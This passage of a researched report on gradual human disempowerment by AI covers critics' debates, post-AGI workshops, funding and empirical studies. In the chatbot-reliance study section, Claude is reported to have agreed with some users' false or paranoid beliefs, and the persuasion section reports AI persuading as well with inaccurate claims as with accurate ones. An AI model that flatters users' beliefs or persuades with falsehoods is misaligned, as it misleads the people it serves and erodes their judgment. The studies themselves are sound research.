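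A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse* replied that interoperability was a great idea but that Greenblatt underestimated how much people could still change the direction of AI development. He thought the race towards independent agents was about 50% a result of culture and earlier choices, and that computers would be much worse to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter answered that full automation offers more than 99% of the value, which would attract developers whatever their culture, though neither percentage comes from a measurement.

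Other commenters doubted that retraining rights would protect anyone. One argued that models are already designed to be helpful, and that most people can type in whatever personal information matters. This commenter thought AI companies are powerful because they make large profits and keep the best models for themselves. Someone else replied that competition among the specialist firms could at least reduce those profits.

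A longer objection was about timing. While AI systems are fairly weak, big companies and government departments will use them more skilfully than ordinary people do. By the time the systems are so good that skill no longer matters, ordinary people will already have lost their influence, and a labourer replaced by robots will have little to bargain with, however good his adviser is. One reply was that powerful groups such as parties, companies and departments want different things, so some of them might defend the scheme.

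A few days later, Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asked whether companies and states would have AI representatives too. If so, they could afford much better ones. A woman who sues a large company today may face better lawyers than her own, but they are still human and she might outwit them. With AI, the company can buy far more thinking than she can. Its systems can also follow a single plan, while citizens' systems each serve a different person's aims. Kulveit still wanted people to have AI representatives, but thought people would also need a state whose purpose was to empower its citizens.

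How much this matters depends on how much a negotiator gains from being smarter. Extra intelligence probably won't help a company much in a refund dispute with a customer who has a receipt, but the better system might win nearly every dispute over the meaning of a 200-page contract. Kulveit's research group had tried to study this by having AI systems bargain with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

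### Testing forecasts on the past

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud described a way to test whether AI can forecast social change. He was working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others to train language models only on text from before a certain date. They could ask a model whose knowledge ends in 1930 about the headlines of 1940, improve their method until the forecasts got better, and then use the same method with a modern model to forecast the headlines of 2035. Duvenaud most wanted forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. A politician who wanted to do something costly could then cite a neutral source's forecast of trouble if it wasn't done.

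A yes-or-no question about the future can give away its answer. Duvenaud said that if a visitor from the future asked him whether Lithuania was about to invade Canada, the question itself would make him start to worry. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to a whole headline. But the model may then score badly because it didn't predict a future president's nickname.

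The project produced a model in April 2026, when Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, announced a system with 13 billion weights. It had learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how much each one surprised it:

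surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

For example, if the model gives a ten-byte phrase a probability of 1 in 1,024, the phrase has 10 bits of surprise, or 1 bit per byte. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a reasonable first check that the method works, but it is weak evidence about forecasting, since a description can have high surprise just because it contains a name like NASA.

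Old text also causes practical problems. When Levine and colleagues trained a model on ordinary machine scans of old pages, it learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some later facts had also leaked into the training text, so Talkie could give a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks could make its forecasts look better than they are. Even so, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

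In April the team planned to release a larger model that summer, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3. It also estimated that enough old text existed to train one that matched the original ChatGPT. Other researchers can already run their own tests because both versions of the current model have an open licence (Willison, 2026). Policy forecasts will be harder to test with a model of any size, because nobody knows, for example, what would have happened if Britain had not left the gold standard in 1931.

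### An index and a constitution

Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus and co-wrote the January paper, was working with Kulveit and others in 2025 on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted to turn the paper's claims into questions that experts and skilled forecasters could answer with probabilities, so that a critic could respond with a forecast instead of another paper.

As of August 2025, it wasn't clear what questions to ask to measure gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual worlds, but it could equally mean that public health had improved. Another possible measure is the share of national income that goes to humans, but if money depended on that measure, hybrids of humans and AI would fight to count as human. Duvenaud also compared people to a turkey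 that takes every meal as evidence that the farmer means well. An index of living standards would be misleading in the same way, so it would also have to measure what people could still change if they wanted to.

In the interview, Duvenaud also proposed that people take *AI constitutions*, the written principles that developers train their models to follow, as seriously as national constitutions. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. A single sentence in such a document could affect millions of people through the advice a model gives them. He expected politicians to win votes by promising to add a line that put some group first. A government could abuse even a rule that AI systems must obey the law, by making it illegal to help its opponents organise.

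National constitutions resist this kind of abuse partly because they are hard to amend. The same difficulty would suit AI poorly because developers keep changing their models' instructions. In August 2025 Duvenaud had no procedure to propose, but he hoped that serious people would eventually deliberate about AI constitutions as carefully as about national ones. Greenblatt's interoperability rule would reduce the stakes by letting users choose among versions of a model, if governments allowed it. Duvenaud doubted that they would, and expected them to use the real danger of biological weapons to justify excessive control.

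### Keeping people necessary or keeping them in charge

Building AI that complements human workers and subsidizing human work would keep people necessary for longer. Drago and Laine's company, Workshop Labs, tried to do this too. Duvenaud, who advised the company, feared that it could speed up gradual disempowerment by encouraging everyone to make a digital copy of themselves.

Interoperability, personal representatives, AI constitutions and bans on AI ownership would keep people in charge after their work had lost its value. These measures could still matter in a fully automated economy, but someone would have to enforce them when people could no longer threaten to strike. Indicators and forecasts are also useful, because people could use them to estimate how much time they have left.

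Keeping people necessary could also help them stay in charge. A union can demand loyal AI representatives for its members while employers still need those members, but ten years later employers may be able to ignore the same demand. Greenblatt also wanted people to negotiate while they still had power, so he and Douglas disagreed mainly about whether researchers could prolong that period. Greenblatt expected any delay to be minor. Even a year might give a parliament time to vote on an interoperability bill it already had, but probably not to draft and pass a new one.

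## Which workshops, training places and funds followed?

Four of the January paper's six authors organised a workshop on the world after AGI less than six months after publishing it. The workshop became a series, and a third meeting is scheduled for May 2026. Training places and funding are harder to count, because a programme about job losses or general AI safety can help with gradual disempowerment without being about it.

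### Vancouver, July 2025

The first workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised it, according to a participant's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the event. The institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a "highly curated" group from universities, companies, government and philanthropy.

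*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025) announced a workshop where the organisers hoped to learn what roles people could play after AGI and which good equilibria, "if any", would be stable. An equilibrium is an arrangement that lasts because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

#### Carlsmith on whether goodness can compete

Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the first keynote. He asked whether good values can survive competition with values that put growth above everything else. He also gave a longer version in San Francisco that month. In it, Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separated several problems that call for different solutions:

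| Problem | Example | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't compete as workers | An AI security guard does a better job for less money | Let AI do the work for human purposes |
| It is hard to give AI good goals | Clicks are easier to measure than wellbeing | Technical alignment research |
| A race harms everyone in it | Two countries build bigger arsenals than either wants | An agreement |
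| Good values are themselves a handicap | One competitor refuses to lie and the other doesn't | Limits on the competition |

Carlsmith had little doubt that AI would eventually outcompete people at almost every kind of work. Even the usual exceptions, such as human priests and poets, would depend on other people still being able to pay them. But he didn't think losing this competition would necessarily defeat human values. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's work serves what the parents care about, and an AI system could do that work instead. Carlsmith found this future strange in many ways, but he wanted to know whether anything would still go wrong if the arrangement worked.

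He thought something frightening remains even after researchers solve alignment, because a good goal can impose an alignment tax of its own, even if getting AI to pursue it takes nothing extra. If the owner of a care home forbids a perfectly obedient AI system to lie to families, a competitor that lies may win more customers. He thought this was the cleanest way to express the worry behind papers like *Gradual Disempowerment*.

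Carlsmith's version also changes Greenblatt's question, which was whether any humans would stay in control. If a ruthless billionaire used loyal AI systems to outgrow everyone else, a human would still be in control, but Carlsmith could say that goodness had lost.

He illustrated the problem with "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In an ordinary arms race, both countries would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to make a deal. Locusts like building weapons, so nobody can offer them a deal they would want. They might also burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because people who want to use the galaxy for something can't copy this plan without destroying what they were competing for.

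The harm from a 1% advantage depends on how the two sides compete for space. If locusts and humans head for the same galaxies and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, the locusts get nearly everything. If they set out in opposite directions and each can defend what it reaches, the locusts' region extends 1% further and is only about 3% larger in volume. Carlsmith said people often assured him that defence would be easy in space, but he was not convinced, though he said he was no expert on the physics.

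Some of Carlsmith's other examples apply on Earth. Good people may refuse to exploit others, have to protect frail human bodies, or stop to consider whether a plan is wrong while a less thoughtful rival goes ahead. Someone in the audience objected that bad values can be a handicap too, since a firm that never lies may find business partners more easily. Carlsmith's list therefore shows that values can affect who wins, but not that good values usually lose.

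The obvious remedy is to stop people from creating locusts, or to limit how powerful locusts can become. Carlsmith also found this frightening, and compared it to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. An authority strong enough to control every competitor might become a tyranny, or prevent anyone from learning and experimenting. He also allowed that a world of locusts might have some value, since beings that build spaceships have to be intelligent and might be conscious. Even so, he concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition. He was more optimistic about agreements to end races that nobody wants.

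#### Will states still look after their citizens?

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology has led states to treat their people worse. According to Schaeffer, the argument starts from the observation that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Competition therefore selects some institutions over others. Under enough competitive pressure, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

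Suppose two hostile countries each spend a tenth of their income on public hospitals. As long as their armies need millions of healthy recruits, the hospitals also add to military strength, which offsets part of their cost. Then self-driving lorries and other machines replace most of the soldiers. A country that closes hospitals to buy more machines becomes stronger, and its rival may feel forced to do the same. Both governments now have one less reason to keep their people healthy, even though the lorries haven't hurt anyone directly.

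Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The first steps of the argument sound like truisms, so the conclusion depends on how strong the competition is. Selection is probably weaker among states than among firms, since firms go bankrupt every day while a state can fall behind its neighbours for decades and survive. But a government can copy a rival without being conquered first, and fear of falling behind may be enough to make it do so.

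Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave a direct rebuttal in the next talk. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies become more common. He argued that if there are only two states, they can settle into an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute adds that this happens only under certain conditions.

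A simple calculation, separate from Patell's model, suggests why the number of states might matter. Suppose each state has a 5% chance per decade of electing or acquiring a government that would sacrifice its citizens' welfare to get ahead, and one such government is enough to start a race. The chance of getting through a decade without a race is then

0.95ⁿ,

where n is the number of states. That is about 90% for two states and only 36% for twenty. Two states can also watch each other more easily, and each knows whom to punish if the agreement fails.

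A contest between the United States and China might be close enough to Patell's case for his result to offer some hope. It would offer less if AI let much smaller countries compete with them, or if one side expected to win outright. MacInnes and Patell could both be right, since MacInnes claimed only that competition sometimes has this effect and Patell described a case in which it need not. Their recorded talks, at 13 and six minutes, are too short to settle how often either case occurs.

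#### The other talks

Richard Ngo, the second keynote speaker, doubted that people could stay equal to the most capable beings of the future. He wanted relations that were unequal but healthy, like those between parents and children. When someone asked how to get such love and care started, he said there was a lot of work to do. He had earlier imagined an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted, and was now trying to combine this with modern ideas about equality. But a good parent prepares a child for independence, and people might never catch up with their AI guardians.

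Two of the shorter talks were about how AI systems learn values from text. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on feedback loops in which AI output influences what people write, and their writing then reinforces the same beliefs in AI. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that future models would learn to behave that way by default. The proposal carries some of the risk Qiu described, because whoever wrote the examples could lock in their own mistakes.

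Fazl Barez of Oxford considered how AI could strengthen governments against their citizens. His concerns included systems that take in huge amounts of data, give no reasons for their conclusions, and decide too quickly for democratic oversight. Aviv Ovadya proposed responding to such pressure by upgrading democracy, for instance with AI delegates that represent citizens. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, suggested learning from corporations, since the law has long tried to make them serve the public. An audience member proposed studying how corporations drift away from their own shareholders and what people have done to stop it. The findings would be useful evidence in the dispute between Greenblatt and Kulveit over whether owners can keep control of organisations they no longer run.

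#### Duvenaud's verdict

In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He didn't think this proved people were doomed. The best plan he knew of was to ask AI what to do and hope property rights would hold.

His verdict deserves some weight, because he and his co-organisers had chosen the speakers and he would have welcomed a solution. But most of the 13 talks described a danger or one part of a remedy, and some lasted only five minutes, so the day was a weak test of whether a plan exists. Greenblatt, who expected owners to get good advice from loyal AI systems, would be less troubled by the plan Duvenaud found inadequate.

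One reader of the summary agreed that there might be no better plan if developers kept their present goals for AI. The reader expected that only capital would matter in a world without work, and suggested basing people's access to AI on something other than how much they pay, but admitted that this would be hard to carry out or even agree on.

Duvenaud wished he had asked the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He thought experts speculated too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish, and that precise predictions would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field was. He also wanted people to notice that there was no plan, and worried that a meeting full of calm experts might reassure them that someone was already dealing with the problem.

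### San Diego and Berkeley

The second workshop met in San Diego on 3 December 2025, the first day of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. Attendance was free but by invitation only. The workshop's title matches the three societal systems in the January paper, except that it uses "governance" instead of "the state".

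The organisers asked participants to assume that AI would transform society and that people would be able to control or align it. Greenblatt's objection starts from the same assumptions. Some participants thought alignment would be easy and wanted to work on what came next, while others thought it would be hard and hoped that raising the subject would persuade people to halt AGI development.

The draft programme listed several people who had written about the problem separately. Korinek was to speak on the economics of transformative AI, Kasirzadeh on human power after AGI, and Deger Turan on concrete mechanisms for a slow loss of control. Beren Millidge, whose essay compared human investors to the landed aristocracy, chose to speak on when competition leads to values people would recognise. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic were also listed, which is some evidence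 of interest within AI companies, although a researcher's talk doesn't commit their employer to anything.

Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic disruption that AI may cause, planned to discuss what a universal basic income would entail. Paying eight billion people $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, or more than a fifth of the world economy, which Shulman puts at $130 trillion. If the economy were twenty times larger, the same payment would take about 1% of output. The difficulty is that many people may need the money before the economy has grown enough to afford it easily.

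The participants in San Diego didn't agree on a plan either. One complained that there had been fairly little technical discussion of economics and politics after AGI, and thought this was mainly because it wasn't anyone's job to think about them.

The organisers scheduled the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) lists three themes: political economy, the roles AI systems might take in society, and cultural and moral change. One question was whether any equilibrium could preserve human values that are not competitive, similar to what Carlsmith had asked in Vancouver.

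Paul Christiano was due to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future", a title that suggests the sort of trajectory Duvenaud had found missing. Critch, who had argued with Christiano about the production web five years earlier, was also on the programme. Krueger's topic was how a pause in AGI development would work in practice. Seb Krier's was "Coasian bargaining at scale", named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by negotiation if it takes little enough time and money. AI representatives might greatly reduce both, but Kulveit's worry about companies with better representatives would still apply.

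The community's growth is hard to judge without attendance figures for the three events. The Berkeley programme was a day longer than the earlier ones and didn't depend on a machine learning conference to bring people to the city.

### Other meetings about life after AGI

"Post-AGI" soon appeared in the titles of events with other aims. Crisostomi, Santilli and colleagues (2026) organised the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. None of them had written the January paper. They asked what research would remain relevant once AGI was widely available, and how human understanding could keep up with automated science.

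The workshop's topic overlaps somewhat with gradual disempowerment. If AI systems make most discoveries and people can't follow the reasoning, scientists could lose influence over what science studies, just as officials could lose influence over laws they don't understand. But the invited talks included *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), on the computing power that models use while answering, and *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* (Clune, 2026). Judging by their titles, these were about what AI can do rather than who will have power. The workshop is better evidence that researchers had started to assume AGI would arrive than that they had taken up gradual disempowerment.

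The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, an event in Seoul alongside the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, had the more hopeful subject of closing the gap between what AI can do and the benefits people share.

### Training places and organisations

The clearest example of training on this problem is the stream that Drago and Laine offered at MATS, the AI safety training programme. According to its description, fellows work on policy and technical ways to prevent gradual disempowerment, with a focus on the economy. Each week, they meet each mentor for half an hour and must produce something for the mentors to criticise.

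One suggested project is to develop an indicator of permanent job loss, which Drago and Laine want to be as simple as METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The difficulty is distinguishing displacement from replacement. AI has displaced a translator if she loses her job to it but finds similar pay as an editor, and has replaced her if it takes over every job she could do within a year of her learning it. Unemployment figures look the same in both cases at first, so a fellow would have to find a measure that distinguishes them early. Drago and Laine also want political indicators that would show whether automation is reducing people's bargaining power.

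In another project, fellows would look for something more durable than cash payments. A government might give people a right to a share of computing power, or tie payments to data centres on its territory, which are hard to move abroad. Fellows would have to explain why such a scheme would survive once the state no longer needed its citizens' labour. Drago and Laine suggest studying why Norway has been so resilient.

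The last project is about the "centaur period", when a person working with AI does better than AI alone. Fellows would look for jobs in which this period could last longest and estimate how many people could do them. Drago and Laine also ask whether a longer period leaves people with more power when it ends. Greenblatt and Douglas had disagreed about this, and an answer would help funders decide whether to pay for tools that prolong the period.

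MATS lists "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics" among Drago's areas of focus, so the programme has a category for problems that don't come from a single misaligned system. But the stream depends on two mentors who now work as technical staff at Thinking Machines, which Workshop Labs joined. Their ideas may reach more users through a larger company. However, the field has lost an independent organisation whose stated purpose was to combat disempowerment, and Workshop Labs' work now has to compete with Thinking Machines' other priorities.

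A fellow in another mentorship programme, run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, wrote about gradual disempowerment in government. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that attention to visible crises can make people lose control. A ministry that spends its flood prevention budget on this month's emergency will eventually lose its best forecasters. Then only an AI system can do the forecasting, and nobody at the ministry can tell when it is wrong. The values people gave the system years earlier may also become hard to change.

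In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to govern falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as letting people contest automated decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These dates come from a mathematical model, not the records of real ministries, so they are better read as an illustration than a forecast. Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency, including protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate over some decisions even if AI would be faster. A country that adopted this would give up efficiency that its rivals might keep, which is the problem MacInnes described.

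Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, who co-wrote the January paper, also have their own research groups. Kulveit leads ACS Research (Alignment of Complex Systems) in Prague, while Duvenaud and Krueger are academics who work on AI safety with students and colleagues. These groups can sustain work on the subject for longer than a workshop can. Positions in them are harder to count as dedicated jobs, because all three researchers also work on other things. For example, Duvenaud's language model trained on old text could be useful for forecasting disempowerment, but also for studying how models generalise.

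### Who pays for the work?

Very few of the known sums are explicitly for gradual disempowerment. Sahoo thanks the company Martian, Philip Quirke and Amir Abdullah for financial support, but gives no amount. Support for one short paper is also weak evidence of how funders see the field. Lack of money had nearly ended the bargaining experiments by Kulveit's group.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, may also support this work. According to a notice on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, the fund estimates that it will give $20–40 million in 2026, including $2–4 million through a round called "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". Work on gradual disempowerment might fit under that title, but so might work on making individuals healthier or more intelligent.

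A full total of funding for work on gradual disempowerment would have to include grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation, as well as two British public bodies, the research funder ARIA and the AI Security Institute. Someone would need to check each grant, because a project on cooperation between AI agents or on democratic oversight could be relevant even if the term "gradual disempowerment" doesn't appear in its description. Until then, a comparison with spending on technical alignment would be guesswork.

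Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published on 22 July 2026, commits a much larger sum, $200 million, to research on the related problem of how society can prepare for AI's economic effects. The fund's priorities are workplaces, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in growth, and public investment. The agenda doesn't mention gradual disempowerment.

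Some of the fund's research could still help. The fund is willing to test accounts that give people capital before AI disrupts their jobs, which resembles Davidson's proposal. It would also pay for studies of who ends up bearing the cost of different taxes on AI. Researchers running long trials of a guaranteed income would look at whether recipients take part in civic life as well as whether they work. Of all this research, the civic part of these trials comes closest to measuring political influence. A trial could show that people with a secure income vote more often, but it could not show whether a government that no longer needed their work would keep paying them.

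The rules also favour large institutions. Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund might support between seven and forty projects. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million or accept proposals from individuals applying for themselves, because it has found many small grants difficult to manage. These limits suit an experiment with thousands of workers, but they rule out most of the small projects on Douglas's list.

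## What has been measured so far?

Researchers have studied how people rely on chatbots, how young workers are faring in jobs that AI could partly do, and how well AI can persuade people. Their findings bear on the early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. There is much less evidence about whether people are losing influence over companies and governments, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

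### Reliance on chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the January paper, so the study isn't independent of Claude or the theory of gradual disempowerment.

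They call someone *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person believes false things, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could tell her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't see it that way. Or it could draft a letter for her to send to the planners that doesn't express her opinion.

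A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to do these things. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

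| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
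| The same, about society and culture, or about health | About 5% each |
| The same, about software development | Below 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could severely distort someone's beliefs. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't count how many people were affected. If every user had one conversation a day and severe cases were spread evenly among users, about 24% of users would have at least one in a year. The cases probably aren't spread evenly, since the rates rise sharply among people who are in distress or emotionally attached to the chatbot.

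In these conversations, Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than invented falsehoods outright, which it rarely did. For example, it agreed that users' relatives or the intelligence services were spying on them. Users usually asked for this agreement and built on it. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

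To look for a trend, the researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase. However, the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations become a larger share of those rated.

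Users gave a thumbs up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. This matters for the January paper's claim about bad incentives, because developers train their models on people's preferences. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values approved much less often than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

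The researchers then tested whether training would make this worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over someone's judgment, collected 32 answers to each, and used a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, to choose among them. Choosing more strictly by its scores barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. Unlike users, Anthropic's preference model therefore didn't seem to favor such answers, but it did little to screen them out either.

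#### From individuals to societies

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that individuals' reliance on AI could weaken people's collective influence. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI also steers the values in their work, important work will reflect human values less and less. For example, a newspaper whose reporters let a chatbot decide who is to blame in each dispute might publish faster than its rivals, and the rivals might then copy the practice.

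These distortions could change a whole society only if they pushed people in a similar direction. A chatbot that agrees with each user would push people in many directions, so some of its effects on an election would cancel out. It would affect the result more if it gave everyone the same moral verdict, even if it misled each person less.

People can also lose collective influence without any of this happening. A translator who loses her job to AI may understand what happened and vote according to her values, and the government may still ignore her. The study's definition doesn't cover her case. It also excludes most lost skills, on the grounds that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are no worse off if they have GPS. But a financial regulator that can't manage without its AI system has lost a skill that matters, even if its officials hold no false beliefs. Low rates in this study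 are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, and higher rates would be only modest evidence for it.

### Young workers and exposed jobs

The January paper's economic argument begins with employers needing fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to look for this. The records come from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. The August 2026 update, with data up to June, found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

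The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one in five young people in the exposed occupations lost a job. The same gap would appear if employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones, or if it grew by about 1% in the exposed occupations and by 25% in the less exposed ones.

The gap has widened steadily since the same economists first reported it in August 2025. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, adds that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Drago and Laine had predicted that AI would affect new graduates first.

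However, critics disputed the original finding as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2026). Timing is one reason to doubt it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), researchers measured how many months university graduates took to find their first job. Those who graduated from 2022 onwards took longer to get jobs with high exposure to AI, but the delays began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Graduates whose first jobs were highly paid also waited longer after 2022, though no longer than in some earlier years. These figures understate the delays because they leave out anyone who found no job within three years.

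Something other than chatbots must have caused the first part of the decline, perhaps a general slowdown in hiring, but that doesn't explain why the gap was still growing in 2026. An economic shock from 2022 could have lasting effects, but it would have to keep hurting young people in exposed jobs more than their peers for four years, without hurting older colleagues in the same occupations. AI is a plausible explanation for at least some of the later widening, though the payroll data alone can't prove it.

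A further difficulty with all such studies is that "exposure" usually means how much of a job AI could do or help with, not whether a particular employer uses it. Two accountancy firms could have equally exposed jobs even if only one had bought an AI system. According to Brookings, an American policy research organisation, several of the best-known studies look for a correlation between a measure of AI exposure or use and employment records. To separate AI's effects from other causes, researchers would need to know which firms adopted it and when.

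*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. Effects on particular kinds of work are easier to find. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. Another study found lower demand for freelance writing and translation but 24% higher demand for machine learning programming. British firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff.

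None of this contradicts the January paper, and the absence of mass unemployment supports its critics less than it might seem. In Korinek and Suh's model, an economy heading for a wage collapse could look healthy for years, much like one where wages keep rising.

Employment is also an indirect measure of economic influence. Labour's share of national income would be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because it measures how much of the economy's spending power comes from work. The two can diverge. If a firm stops hiring graduates and doubles the pay of its senior staff, labour's share might not fall, but young people would have less money and fewer ways into the profession. If the firm instead keeps everyone on at the same pay while AI triples its revenue, labour's share falls steeply even though no one loses a job.

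### Changing people's minds

The January paper's claims about culture are harder to test, but one of their premises is that AI can compete with people at spreading ideas. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing this premise, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

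In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Other participants chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, as a baseline.

| Human persuaders | Advantages | How much more AI changed people's ratings |
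|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | A £10 bonus for the best | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, typically 10,000 earlier conversations in their careers | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research, a vote on which issues to argue | 4.6 points |

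Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group of people. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The gap between debaters and AI was 6.0 points without coaching and 4.1 points with it, comparing each group with the AI systems in its own experiment, but the debaters' improvement could have been chance.

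Speed explains most of the AI's lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait as long as a person would, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation also fell from 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was.

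Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing someone's mind, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A company that trains an AI system only to persuade would therefore have little reason to make it truthful.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the baseline, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity.

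The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation. A single conversation thus does little lasting damage to anyone's independence, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

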